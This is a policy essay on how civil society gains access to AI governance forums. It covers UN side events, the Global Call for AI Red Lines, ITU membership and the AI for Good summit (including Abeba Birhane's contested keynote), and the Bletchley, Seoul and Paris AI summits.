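Most organisations that want to reach diplomats in New York have to settle for a side event. An NGO with consultative status is eligible to hold one, but it normally can't book a conference room at Headquarters on its own. A government's mission to the UN, or a UN department or agency, has to sponsor the event and request the room. Because its name goes on the invitation, the sponsor has good reason to check the title and speakers first. Interpretation and other technical services usually cost extra.

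These conditions become harder to meet during the high-level week in late September, when presidents and prime ministers address the General Assembly. More ministers are in the building than at any other time, but official meetings take up most of the rooms and security staff close off large areas. To get in that week, holders of an annual NGO pass normally also need a ticket or a second pass for a particular event, so a sponsor has to find entry passes as well as a room. The UN's cash shortage, which caused the NGO Committee to lose a meeting in 2026, probably also leaves fewer staff for optional events.

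Many organisers therefore hold their events elsewhere in Manhattan. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions events across town on AI's uses and its effects on peace, human rights and development. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 reception at Nigeria House also used an outside venue. Such venues free NGOs from the UN's rules on rooms and passes, but they do not make busy ministers more likely to attend.

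### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley gained access to the Assembly hall in September 2025. They had written the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. More than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio, Hinton and several former heads of state.

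The call left the choice of red lines to governments. Its organisers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission. A diplomat worried about human rights and one worried about loss of control could support the call for different reasons.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the call on 22 September in a speech at the opening of the high-level week. She had signed the call and was an invited speaker, so its organisers did not need a sponsor for a room or any status of their own. Two days later Bengio, another signatory, briefed the Security Council.

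To put a proposal before the Assembly, a state has to submit a draft resolution and find votes for it; a speech is not enough. Ressa could present the call to world leaders, but none of them had to respond.

By early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not reached the agreement that the call demanded. AI had come up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's general debate, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation describes governments working through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new processes, including the Global Dialogue. Unlike a red line, which is meant to forbid something beforehand, an incident deal is useful once something has already gone wrong.

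The ban on AI-built biological weapons that Amodei requested and a treaty against autonomous weapons would both have counted as red lines. A company proposed the ban, and the campaign for the treaty began many years before the call. Even if governments adopt either, it will be hard to say how much Ressa's speech contributed. American opposition to global rules explains the missed deadline better than any rule on access.

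### One willing state

An outsider with a host government needs very little other support at UN Headquarters. One government can sponsor a side event on a subject even if the other 192 are indifferent to it, and a Council president can invite someone to give a briefing unless the other members vote against the speaker. The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that the other 127 support.

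Loss-of-control warnings have benefited from the Council president's discretion over meetings because they accuse no government, come from famous scientists, and let the presiding country present itself as far-sighted. Britain was preparing its AI safety summit at Bletchley when it invited Clark and Zeng. France, which held its own AI summit in 2025, could call the executives within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face because its presidency happened to fall in September. Under a president who saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity, the Council might not have heard the same warnings for months.

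An NGO is less likely to find a mission to host its event if the subject embarrasses that mission's allies, suppliers or police. Governments do sponsor criticism of their rivals, so an NGO that documents surveillance in one country may still find a mission to help it, though it would then appear to be serving that mission's interests. Groups that blame a whole industry have fewer likely sponsors. Altman and Amodei did raise the concentration of power, but an NGO that wants to break up large AI companies is unlikely to have chosen them to make its case.

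Mozambique sat on the Security Council in 2023 and 2024 and held its presidency in March 2023 and May 2024. This would have given the hypothetical group in Maputo an unusual opportunity, because it would have had to persuade only its own foreign ministry that the Council should devote a meeting to the people who label images for military AI. Since January 2025, it would have had to persuade a foreign government instead.

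## The International Telecommunication Union, its paid membership and the AI for Good programme

Companies, universities and NGOs can pay to join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The Security Council and the CCW offer outsiders nothing similar. The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July* (2026). It dates from 1865 and has traditionally coordinated radio frequencies and satellite orbits and set technical standards. Global Partners Digital notes that its role in internet and digital governance has grown over the past decade.

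The ITU also runs AI for Good, an annual public event in Geneva. Organisations that join the ITU can help write its standards, work that few people outside the industry follow. A slot at AI for Good offers a large audience, but participants make no decisions there.

### What the fees buy

The ITU has three Sectors, which deal with radio communication, standards and development. Each has study groups, where specialists draft technical documents. Outsiders join in one of three classes:

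| | Sector Member | Associate | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee, radio or standards | CHF 31,800 per Sector | CHF 10,600 | CHF 3,975 for all three Sectors |
| Annual fee, development | CHF 7,950 | CHF 3,975 | Included |
| Lowest reduced fee | CHF 3,975 | CHF 1,987.50 | CHF 1,987.50 |
| Study groups | All in its Sector | One | All |
| Submitting papers and joining debates there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
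| Final decision on a standard | Yes | No | No |
| Chairing a study group | Yes | No | No |
| ITU Council | Observers, three members per Sector | No | No |
| Plenipotentiary Conference | Observers who may not speak | No | No |

ITU's *Participation* and *Membership categories* set out the rights, and its price list gives the fees. The fees are based on a unit that the ITU Council has set at CHF 63,600 for 2026 and 2027. A Sector Member in the standardization sector pays half a unit, and a university in a rich country pays a sixteenth of a unit.

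Study group members submit written contributions, comment on drafts and negotiate until they reach a consensus, and then adopt the text. All three classes can take part before adoption, but among the paying members only Sector Members share in the final decision. A university researcher can therefore write the first draft, lead the work on it as rapporteur and chair a working party, but has no say in whether the group adopts the text. States confirmed this in a 2018 resolution, in which they also acknowledged that universities' intellectual contributions "far outweigh their financial contributions". Observers were in a similar position in the GGE chair's consultations on autonomous weapons.

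Some organisations pay less or nothing. Sector Members from the poorest countries get the reduced fee, but the radio and standards sectors limit it to newcomers and exclude subsidiaries of multinationals based in rich countries. Associates with fewer than 250 employees and revenue below CHF 15 million can also pay less if their government certifies them as small enterprises. The ITU's *Terms & Conditions* also allow a full exemption for regional and other international organisations that meet several criteria, such as being non-profit. The exemption depends on reciprocity, which presumably means that these organisations give the ITU comparable access to their own work. A global network of digital rights groups could ask for this exemption, while a privacy group that works only in Brazil would have to pay.

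The fee is trivial for a large company, so it cannot explain why some stay away. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained to an audience in Geneva in July 2026 that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, whereas his Chinese colleagues had planned and organised their participation. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* uses his remark to argue that governance happens in standards bodies when governments cannot agree on treaties, and that China has understood this better than other countries. If so, Western companies have given up some influence that the rules allowed them.

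### Approval by the applicant's own government

An organisation based in one country normally applies through its national telecommunications authority, which must approve the application. Some governments let organisations write directly to the ITU's Secretary-General, who then asks the government for its view. If the government does not object within four months, the Secretary-General sends a reminder. After four more months without an objection, the ITU treats the application as approved. A government can also leave the decision to the Secretary-General.

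Under this no-objection procedure, only the applicant's own government can object. This protects applicants from hostile foreign governments, which can object in the NGO Committee and the UN's cyber talks. But an organisation that documents surveillance by its own government depends on that government for admission, and the government can later end its membership with six months' notice.

International and regional organisations apply directly to the Secretary-General, under procedures set by the Council. A large international group may therefore avoid both the fee and the government assessment that a small national group faces.

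The hypothetical NGO in Maputo could become an Associate in the development Sector for CHF 1,987.50 a year, probably less than the cost of sending one person to Geneva for a week. Because Mozambique has a low average income, the NGO could also join the standards Sector as a full Sector Member for CHF 3,975, with a share in final decisions. It would first have to persuade the Mozambican authority that a group studying drones and data workers deals with telecommunications. The ITU Convention, one of the ITU's founding treaties, requires this of applicants that are not operators, scientific or industrial organisations, or financial or development institutions. The NGO would then need someone able to follow technical drafts for several years, which would cost much more than the fee.

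### The Council and the Plenipotentiary Conference

Paying members have far fewer rights in the bodies that govern the ITU. The Council, which has 48 member states, admits only nine Sector Members as observers, three from each Sector. These observers can read Council documents but cannot submit papers or join the debates.

The Plenipotentiary Conference meets every four years for three weeks. It sets the ITU's general policies and financial plan, elects its leaders and can amend its treaties and rules of procedure. The 2022 conference drew 2,945 participants from 183 member states and 66 observer organisations, according to ITU's *Introduction to PP-26* (2025).

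For the 2026 conference in Doha, the ITU invited its member states, Palestine, the UN and its agencies, regional telecommunications bodies, intergovernmental satellite operators and its Sector Members. The list has no separate category for NGOs, so an NGO needs Sector membership to attend in its own name. Sector Members cannot speak or submit papers, though some must contribute to the cost of the conference. Associates and universities cannot attend.

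An outsider who wants to influence the conference therefore has to go through a government. The Internet Society, a non-profit that defends the open internet, asked its national chapters to contact their countries' delegations and give its briefing to their ministries. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) also invites technical experts to analyse proposals that could affect the internet. This method works best for an organisation with chapters in many countries and a position that some governments already share. Governments also choose their own delegates, so a friendly ministry can include an outside expert in its delegation.

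The ITU keeps many conference papers and working documents in a password-protected system called TIES. A contact person in each member organisation approves its users. Sector Members can open the protected documents of the Plenipotentiary and the Council, while Associates can open only those of their own study group. Some papers on AI are public, such as ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), which the Secretary-General wrote for a Council working group.

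### What the 2026 conference decided on AI

States brought six proposals to Doha for changing *Resolution 214* (2022), the ITU's main resolution on AI, which they had adopted four years earlier. The resolution opens by recalling the UN's development goals and earlier work on the digital divide. Of the six risk framings, it starts from unequal access.

The United States had helped propose that resolution but now wanted to rewrite it. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski reports that the American draft replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the resolution, considered the other five proposals modest. They came from Australia; the African, Arab and European groups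 of states; and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

The American ban would have restricted civil society more than any fee does. A rights group that had paid for membership and won its government's approval could still have attended a study group, but the ITU could no longer have worked on the subject the group came to discuss.

The conference ended on 27 November 2026. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed its Final Acts, the collected decisions. Gibson (2026) notes in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that these decisions will shape ITU's work programmes. ITU announced a consensus on AI in a headline in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the priorities included AI standards for security and interoperability, and more technical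 expertise in developing countries.

The ITU could pursue all of these priorities with or without a ban on work about ethics, so it is unclear from them what became of the American proposal. The provisional Final Acts would settle the question, but the ITU posted them for authorised users only. Members of the public could therefore read that governments had agreed on AI but could not check the agreed wording.

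The conference can change observers' rights and access to documents, but none of the priorities in CircleID's account concerns either. The main argument about openness in Doha was over the ITU's remit. The Internet Society opposed giving the agency more control over internet architecture and identifiers, which other bodies manage together with companies, engineers and civil society. If states moved this work to the ITU, those groups would lose rights they have now.

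### Who chooses the AI for Good programme

Getting into AI for Good is much easier. eTrade for all's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* advertised both free entry and a VIP ticket. The ITU organised the summit with more than 40 other UN agencies, and Switzerland co-convened it. ITU (2025) reported that more than 11,000 people from 169 countries came to Geneva that week for AI for Good and a conference on the information society.

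The programme covered more than product demonstrations. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* lists sessions on verification, AI security, food systems, skills and standards, and on policies to reduce the AI divide between countries. But a free ticket does not give a visitor the right to ask for the floor. The organisers choose the speakers for the main stage and offer each speaker a format.

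The format affects what a speaker can say. In a keynote, the speaker prepares the argument and slides, while in a "fireside chat" an interviewer asks the questions. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had turned down an invitation to a fireside chat every year as not worth the time. She accepted in 2025 because the organisers offered a keynote.

Sponsors also support the event. The ITU Convention allows the Secretary-General to accept voluntary contributions in money or in kind if any conditions attached to them fit the agency's purposes and programmes. The Secretary-General must report the origin and proposed use of each contribution to the Council. This rule presumably covers sponsorship of AI for Good and lets governments see who contributed, but it does not prevent organisers from favouring a sponsor who has not asked for anything in return.

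Critics often mention that technology companies supplied almost half of the speakers in 2025. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, cite this as a sign of "corporate capture" but do not explain how anyone counted. The figure closely matches one that Birhane published after the summit, which is easier to check. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, used the affiliations on the event's website to classify the speakers on the Centre Stage, the main one:

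| Affiliation | Speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 37 | 45.1% |
| Academia | 5 | 6.1% |
| Civil society | 3 | 3.7% |
| All others | 37 | 45.1% |
| Total | 82 | 100% |

The last group, which Birhane does not break down in the text, is presumably mostly government and UN officials. If so, officials and companies had about the same number of places, and everyone else shared eight.

"Almost half of the speakers" is therefore too broad. The count excludes the workshops and smaller stages, where the balance may have been different, and "industry" is not quite the same as technology companies. It also counts a five-minute greeting the same as a long panel. Birhane had just been in a dispute with the organisers, but anyone could repeat the count from the public programme. The count covers only 2025, so it cannot show whether the balance improved the following year.

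Companies had a somewhat larger share of the Security Council's outside briefers on AI, but those meetings had room for only a few guests. AI for Good had 82 places on its main stage alone and gave three to civil society.

### Birhane's keynote

Birhane's talk, "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism", was scheduled for 10:45 on 8 July 2025, the opening day. She had sent the organisers her abstract more than a month earlier and her slides a week earlier. The abstract questioned what "good" meant and called for confronting power. Early on the morning of the talk, the organisers emailed to ask her to come and rehearse.

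She arrived just after eight. The organisers praised her work at length, then told her that she could not go on stage with those slides. She could change the keynote into a fireside chat without visuals or revise the presentation. Birhane chose to revise it, thinking it better to deliver some of the message than none, and they went through the slides one by one. As she told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, the changes were these:

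- She removed the references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel.
- She replaced the word "genocide" with "war crimes".
- She removed a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data.

One slide remained in dispute. It called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted Birhane to remove the image or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not incriminate those five companies. She refused, and they told her to withdraw. About ten minutes later they changed their minds. Another speaker had casually suggested calling *The New York Times*, and Birhane suspects this made letting her speak seem less risky than stopping her. She gave the talk with the slide in it.

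The audience still heard Birhane strongly criticise the industry. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her argument that companies sell products as "AI-powered" while relying on human labour, and that algorithms consistently harm marginalised people wherever governments and companies use them. Her main example was software that allocates welfare benefits. Her slides, *AI for Social Good* (Birhane, 2025), also cited research on AI tools that fall short of their makers' claims.

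The organisers accepted the general account of present harms and objected mainly to names. A keynote could accuse "AI systems" of hurting the poor, but Birhane almost lost the slot for linking named companies or a named state to specific crimes. Warnings about loss of control avoid that risk because they need not name anyone.

The ITU answered that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. Coda Story, which published the reply, noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. The official video lacks the first five or six minutes of the talk, and Birhane said the organisers did not explain why.

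The organisers may have had respectable motives. As a UN agency that works for all its member states, the ITU might not want speakers to use its main stage to accuse one of them of genocide, or to accuse companies of crimes without giving them a chance to reply. The suggestion of adding hundreds of logos is consistent with not wanting to single anyone out. But the ITU says speakers express personal views, so an audience would have had little reason to take the slides for the agency's position. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also had people among the summit's speakers, which gave the companies a better opportunity to answer than most targets of criticism get.

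The organisers' decision to raise objections only two hours before the talk is the hardest part to defend. If they had objected when the slides arrived, Birhane would have had a week to rewrite the talk, find sources that satisfied them, or withdraw and explain why, but by then she could only bargain. A published rule that set a deadline for objections and required written reasons would have prevented most of this. The reply quoted by Coda Story does not include a promise to adopt such a rule.

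Such a rule would protect only the speakers whom the organisers invite. Birhane told Goudarzi that another invitation was "very unlikely". An organiser who wants to avoid a repeat can choose a less troublesome keynote speaker the next year without visibly censoring any slides.

Birhane made the cut material public by publishing the original slides next to the altered ones, and later gave the full talk at MozFest, a festival on internet activism, as the podcast Computer Says Maybe reported. The dispute probably brought the missing slides more readers than they would otherwise have had, though perhaps few of them were the officials who had been in the hall.

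### July 2026, on the main stage and across town

AI for Good returned to the Palexpo convention centre from 7 to 10 July 2026, just after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ITU Secretary-General's keynote, *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026), began with the Dialogue, where leaders from more than 160 countries had discussed how to govern AI for the benefit of all humanity. ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) described the week as combining technology showcases with governance talks in support of "safe and responsible" AI. It reported more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, a count that again included those at the information society forum.

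Official language like this can fit any framing of AI risk without committing the speaker to one. Taddei was more pointed in his complaint about Western executives, and he treated AI standards as a contest between countries. Neither he nor Bogdan-Martin was there to represent people harmed by AI systems.

Some civil society organisations spoke at the neighbouring World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, which the ITU coordinates with other UN agencies. Members of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) took part from 6 to 9 July. APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes one session on how gender-specific indicators could build equality into AI governance. These groups took part in the official week but did not speak on the AI for Good main stage.

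On the morning of 9 July, an alliance of civil society organisations held a session elsewhere in Geneva, at DiploFoundation, a diplomatic training organisation based in the World Meteorological Organization's building. The partners included the Arab Reform Initiative and two African groups that work on women and technology, Pollicy and WOUGNET. Forus' *AI for good, but for whom?* (2026) invited trade unions, lawyers, technologists and policymakers to discuss how AI governance could correct imbalances of power, recognise labour and prevent harm, especially in poorer countries.

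Those topics cover present harms to workers and the concentration of power, two of the framings for which sponsors are hardest to find at UN Headquarters. The invitation shows what the organisers planned but not how many diplomats came, and it does not suggest that the ITU had refused the organisers a room. Diplo led the alliance, and its own premises may have been the easiest choice.

Because the event was off site, delegates at Palexpo, which is next to the airport, could not drop in between sessions, so it probably attracted mostly people who already cared about its subject. But the organisers could choose their own speakers, and nobody else could review the slides. They also streamed the session, so the group in Maputo could have joined on Zoom and talked about the people who label images for military AI, without a flight, a visa or a membership fee.

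### The ITU's case for its model

The ITU defends AI for Good partly by pointing to its reach. In a press release that IISD summarises, it presents the summit's governance dialogues as a way to include developing countries in discussions that shape the digital future. The claim has some merit, because free entry removes one barrier and few other AI events bring together people from 177 countries. But the attendance figures combine two events and include people who only listened, so they don't show who got to speak. A minister from a small country may learn a great deal at Palexpo but hear mostly from companies and other officials.

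A shortage of funds is another possible defence for relying on paying members and sponsors, though it is weaker for membership than for AI for Good. For 2026 and 2027, the ITU's member states contribute nearly 356 units of CHF 318,000, or about CHF 113 million a year. A thousand companies and other members paying CHF 31,800 each would add about CHF 32 million, and the real sum is probably lower because universities and small firms pay much less. The ITU could therefore offer national non-profits the same fee exemption as international ones without much risk to its budget.

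Funding for the ITU's AI work is less secure. The Secretary-General had to request additional money for it in 2026, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*. If sponsors withdrew, the ITU might have to charge for tickets that are now free, which would hurt small organisations first. Dependence on sponsors also gives organisers a reason to protect companies from embarrassment. That motive could explain the cuts to Birhane's slides, but a fear of offending governments, which supply most of the agency's regular income, would explain the removal of material about Gaza at least as well.

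The strongest argument for including companies is their technical expertise. Their engineers know how their systems work and what a standard would cost to apply, and a study group without them would write standards that nobody used. The summit's purpose also attracts companies. *International Telecommunication Union’s Contribution to the priority theme* says that ITU's AI work since 2017 has aimed to identify practical applications that solve global problems, and those who have applications to show are often selling them.

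The companies' expertise is a better reason for their place in the study groups than for their share of the main stage. Academics can judge whether an AI product works and usually have no stake in its sale, but they had only five of the 82 places in Birhane's count.

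## The AI summits of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, where governments chose the guests

The first three AI summits admitted people mainly by invitation, whereas anyone could get a free ticket to AI for Good in 2025. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024 and France the third in Paris in February 2025. The series has had no charter, secretariat or standing rules, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls it "an improvised sequence of summits". The paper notes that the host has typically decided who takes part, and that the main subject has largely followed the host's national priorities. The host also decides which guests attend which sessions.

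An uninvited organisation is worse off than an applicant to the NGO Committee, which has published criteria, asks its questions in open session and records each deferral. A summit host has no criteria and takes no applications, so nobody can count the organisations it excluded. It can also be hard to find out who attended. Before Bletchley, the British government published only the names of organisations and governments. When a member of parliament asked who had attended on their behalf, the government replied that a more detailed list would follow and that it was still checking data protection rules (UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024)).

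### How Britain chose the subject

British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the first summit in June 2023. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). At one meeting, Sunak asked the chief executives of three AI companies why they had signed it and invited them to the summit, according to a Time article reposted on Magzter.

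The UK government invited nearly everyone else after it had set the summit's subject. It published five objectives in early September, the same week its representatives began talks with other countries and some AI companies. It published the scope on 25 September, the programme on 16 October and the guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The chief executives were the exception, because their warning had helped frame the subject before there was a guest list.

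*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit, limits the event's scope to the most capable general-purpose models and a few dangerous narrower systems. Officials wanted to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and thought existing international processes were the best place to discuss misinformation, discrimination and mass automation.

That division of labour was reasonable in theory, but *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies attend the summits and ignore other international forums. A trade union that took its concerns to those forums would probably not have met the executives there.

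### The Bletchley guest list

The government had planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's list of confirmed guests has 120 entries. It puts 46 of them under the single heading "academia and civil society", which the last five rows before the total divide by type and main concern:

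| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | China, Kenya, United States |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, techUK |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |
| Universities | 17 | Oxford, National University of Singapore |
| Academies, research institutes and funders | 10 | Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Groups mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI | 7 | Future of Life Institute, Centre for AI Safety |
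| Groups mainly concerned with rights and present harms | 7 | Algorithmic Justice League, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Think tanks and others with a broader agenda | 5 | RAND, Brookings |
| Total | 120 | |

Sorting groups by concern takes some judgement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on severe risks, but at the summit it signed a statement about present harms. Two organisations in the industry section, Apollo Research and Conjecture, were also mainly worried about severe risks, and including them would make the count nine to seven. The universities can't be sorted at all. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, employs both Stuart Russell, who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and Deborah Raji, who signed the statement on present harms.

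The list included equal numbers of groups focused on loss of control and on present harms, so it gives only limited support to the claim that Bletchley's invitations favoured loss-of-control concerns. But a group working on loss of control had a much better chance of being invited. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter about present harms in the week of the summit, while far fewer organisations worked full time on loss of control in 2023. The list included no trade unions.

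Industry got more places than any kind of campaign group. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would come. But the final list also included Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the defence company Helsing. Half of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

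### What the guests discussed

The programme was wider than the official scope. On the first day, guests split into four roundtables on risks, which covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, including bias, election disruption and inequality.

The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. The roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called the risks of existing AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Both conclusions appear in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's collection of the chairs' summaries.

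Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended that day. His paper for the Blavatnik School of Government, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, says that fears of extinction dominated some of the discussions, but far from all. It also says that Meta, whose representatives included Yann LeCun, argued the optimists' case forcefully. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, concentrated on practical risks in her speech, so present harms had a powerful advocate whether or not NGOs were invited.

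Twelve of the civil society guests, including Schaake and Raji, issued a joint statement on the opening day. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and require independent testing, and said companies should not assess their own work. CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) also contains their complaint that "only a small subset of civil society actors" had been invited.

Access was much tighter on the second day. Sunak met a small group from the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). A second session added the companies and a few academics and civil society representatives. Three were from civil society, according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.

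One of the three was Amba Kak, who directs AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry. Corporate power was not on the agenda, but she told the leaders and executives at the summit's most exclusive meeting that a handful of companies controlled the data, chips and cloud computing on which AI depends, and that this was bad for democracy. She called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

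Admitting critics of the agenda had no visible effect on the result. The governments and companies in that session agreed on testing new models before release, which addressed the risks that Britain had chosen in September. The chair's summary mentions that many participants wanted present harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks.

### The open letter and the fringe

The open letter appeared two days before the summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI, had coordinated it. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks, and said people were already losing jobs or being refused loans because of algorithms. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Access Now and the American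 union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

Mozilla and AI Now signed the letter although both were on the guest list. The unions had the strongest case for complaint, because they represent tens of millions of workers and had no place at the summit.

The UK government responded that it had consulted people before the summit. It counted 24 events with businesses, academics and charities, where participants raised concerns about deepfakes, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. Foreign delegates did not hear these concerns from the people who had raised them with British officials.

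The timing also limited what the events could change. Officials had promised that four workshops with partner organisations would feed directly into the planning. But all four took place after the government had published the scope, and two of them, on 17 and 25 October, took place after it had published the programme.

Outside the summit, the AI Fringe ran events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. It was open to the public, and its organisers wanted to include communities that such discussions usually neglect. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the company Faculty, which both helped edit *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, were also on the Bletchley list. A panel of 11 members of the public followed the fringe and discussed it, according to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*. The panel recommended a system of governance centred on citizens.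 The organisers of the AI Fringe later saw some of the issues it had raised reflected in British policy on AI, though not in any summit text.

Another London event, the AI and Society Forum, took place on 31 October, the day before ministers met at Bletchley. At the forum, the TUC's Mary Towers described software that recruits, directs and assesses workers. Abeba Birhane, who later had the dispute over slides at AI for Good, called talk of extinction a smokescreen for companies that wanted to evade responsibility. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports both talks.

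### Seoul kept the guests and widened the subject

South Korea and Britain organised the second summit together. They reused the Bletchley invitation list, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. This time the hosts settled the guest list before the agenda. They then added innovation and inclusivity to the original topic of safety, The Korea Times (2024) reported.

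They divided the participants between three gatherings:

| Gathering | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' session, 21 May, online | G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia; heads of the UN, EU and OECD; selected companies | Seoul Declaration, signed by ten countries and the EU |
| Ministers' session, 22 May | A larger group of countries, including China, with people from industry, academia and civil society | Ministerial statement, signed by 27 countries and the EU |
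| AI Global Forum, 22 May | Ministers, officials and invited experts | Panel discussions |

Asia News Network's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* is the source for the membership of the leaders' session, and the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is the source for the numbers of signatories.

When hosts leave a country out of a session, later readers can easily mistake its missing signature for a decision not to sign. The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders' session, to which the hosts had not invited China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, nevertheless describes China as having refrained from signing it.

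The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 20 governments as participants, including the two hosts. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were on the Bletchley list but not this one, despite the summit's new theme of inclusivity. More countries signed the ministers' statement than appear on the list, so either the list is incomplete or some governments signed without taking part. The civil society guests again came from both camps, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

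*Global AI Experts Unite*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the AI Global Forum held a session on digital rights. South Korea's foreign minister greeted "my fellow Ministers" when he opened the forum (Cho, 2024, *Opening Remarks*), so officials attended at least the start. But the forum ran in parallel with the Seoul summit, and the companies made their commitments elsewhere.

Sixteen companies signed those commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which had not been on the Bletchley list. Each promised to write and apply a safety framework that would keep the risks from its most advanced models tolerable. Deshmukh and colleagues object that such promises cover a narrow range of future risks and deal much less with work, competition or children's safety. The promises concerned advanced AI, which the companies had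 been invited to discuss, so the wider theme had little effect on what they signed.

### Paris widened both

France chose a broader subject for the Paris summit and so needed more participants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists five workstreams: AI as a public good, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. The labour market, which Britain had left to other forums, now had its own workstream, and safety, previously the main subject, became part of one of the five.

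The Paris organisers included people from outside government on a steering committee and set up working groups that met before the summit. Velasco and colleagues describe the groups as open and mention affiliated events as another way to take part. The hypothetical NGO in Maputo could have offered such a group its research on the people who label images, whereas Bletchley had no comparable route for an uninvited foreign organisation. France also consulted citizens and specialist organisations online in the autumn of 2024.

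More than 1,000 people took part in Paris, according to Alanoca and Okolo. But access to the main summit was restricted, so outsiders could contribute for months and still be absent when the leaders met. Hickok and colleagues judge that the working groups' impact varied.

The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, covers wider access to AI, working conditions, sustainability and the need to avoid market concentration. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Its priorities are so broad that the organisers of almost any public consultation could claim it had influenced them.

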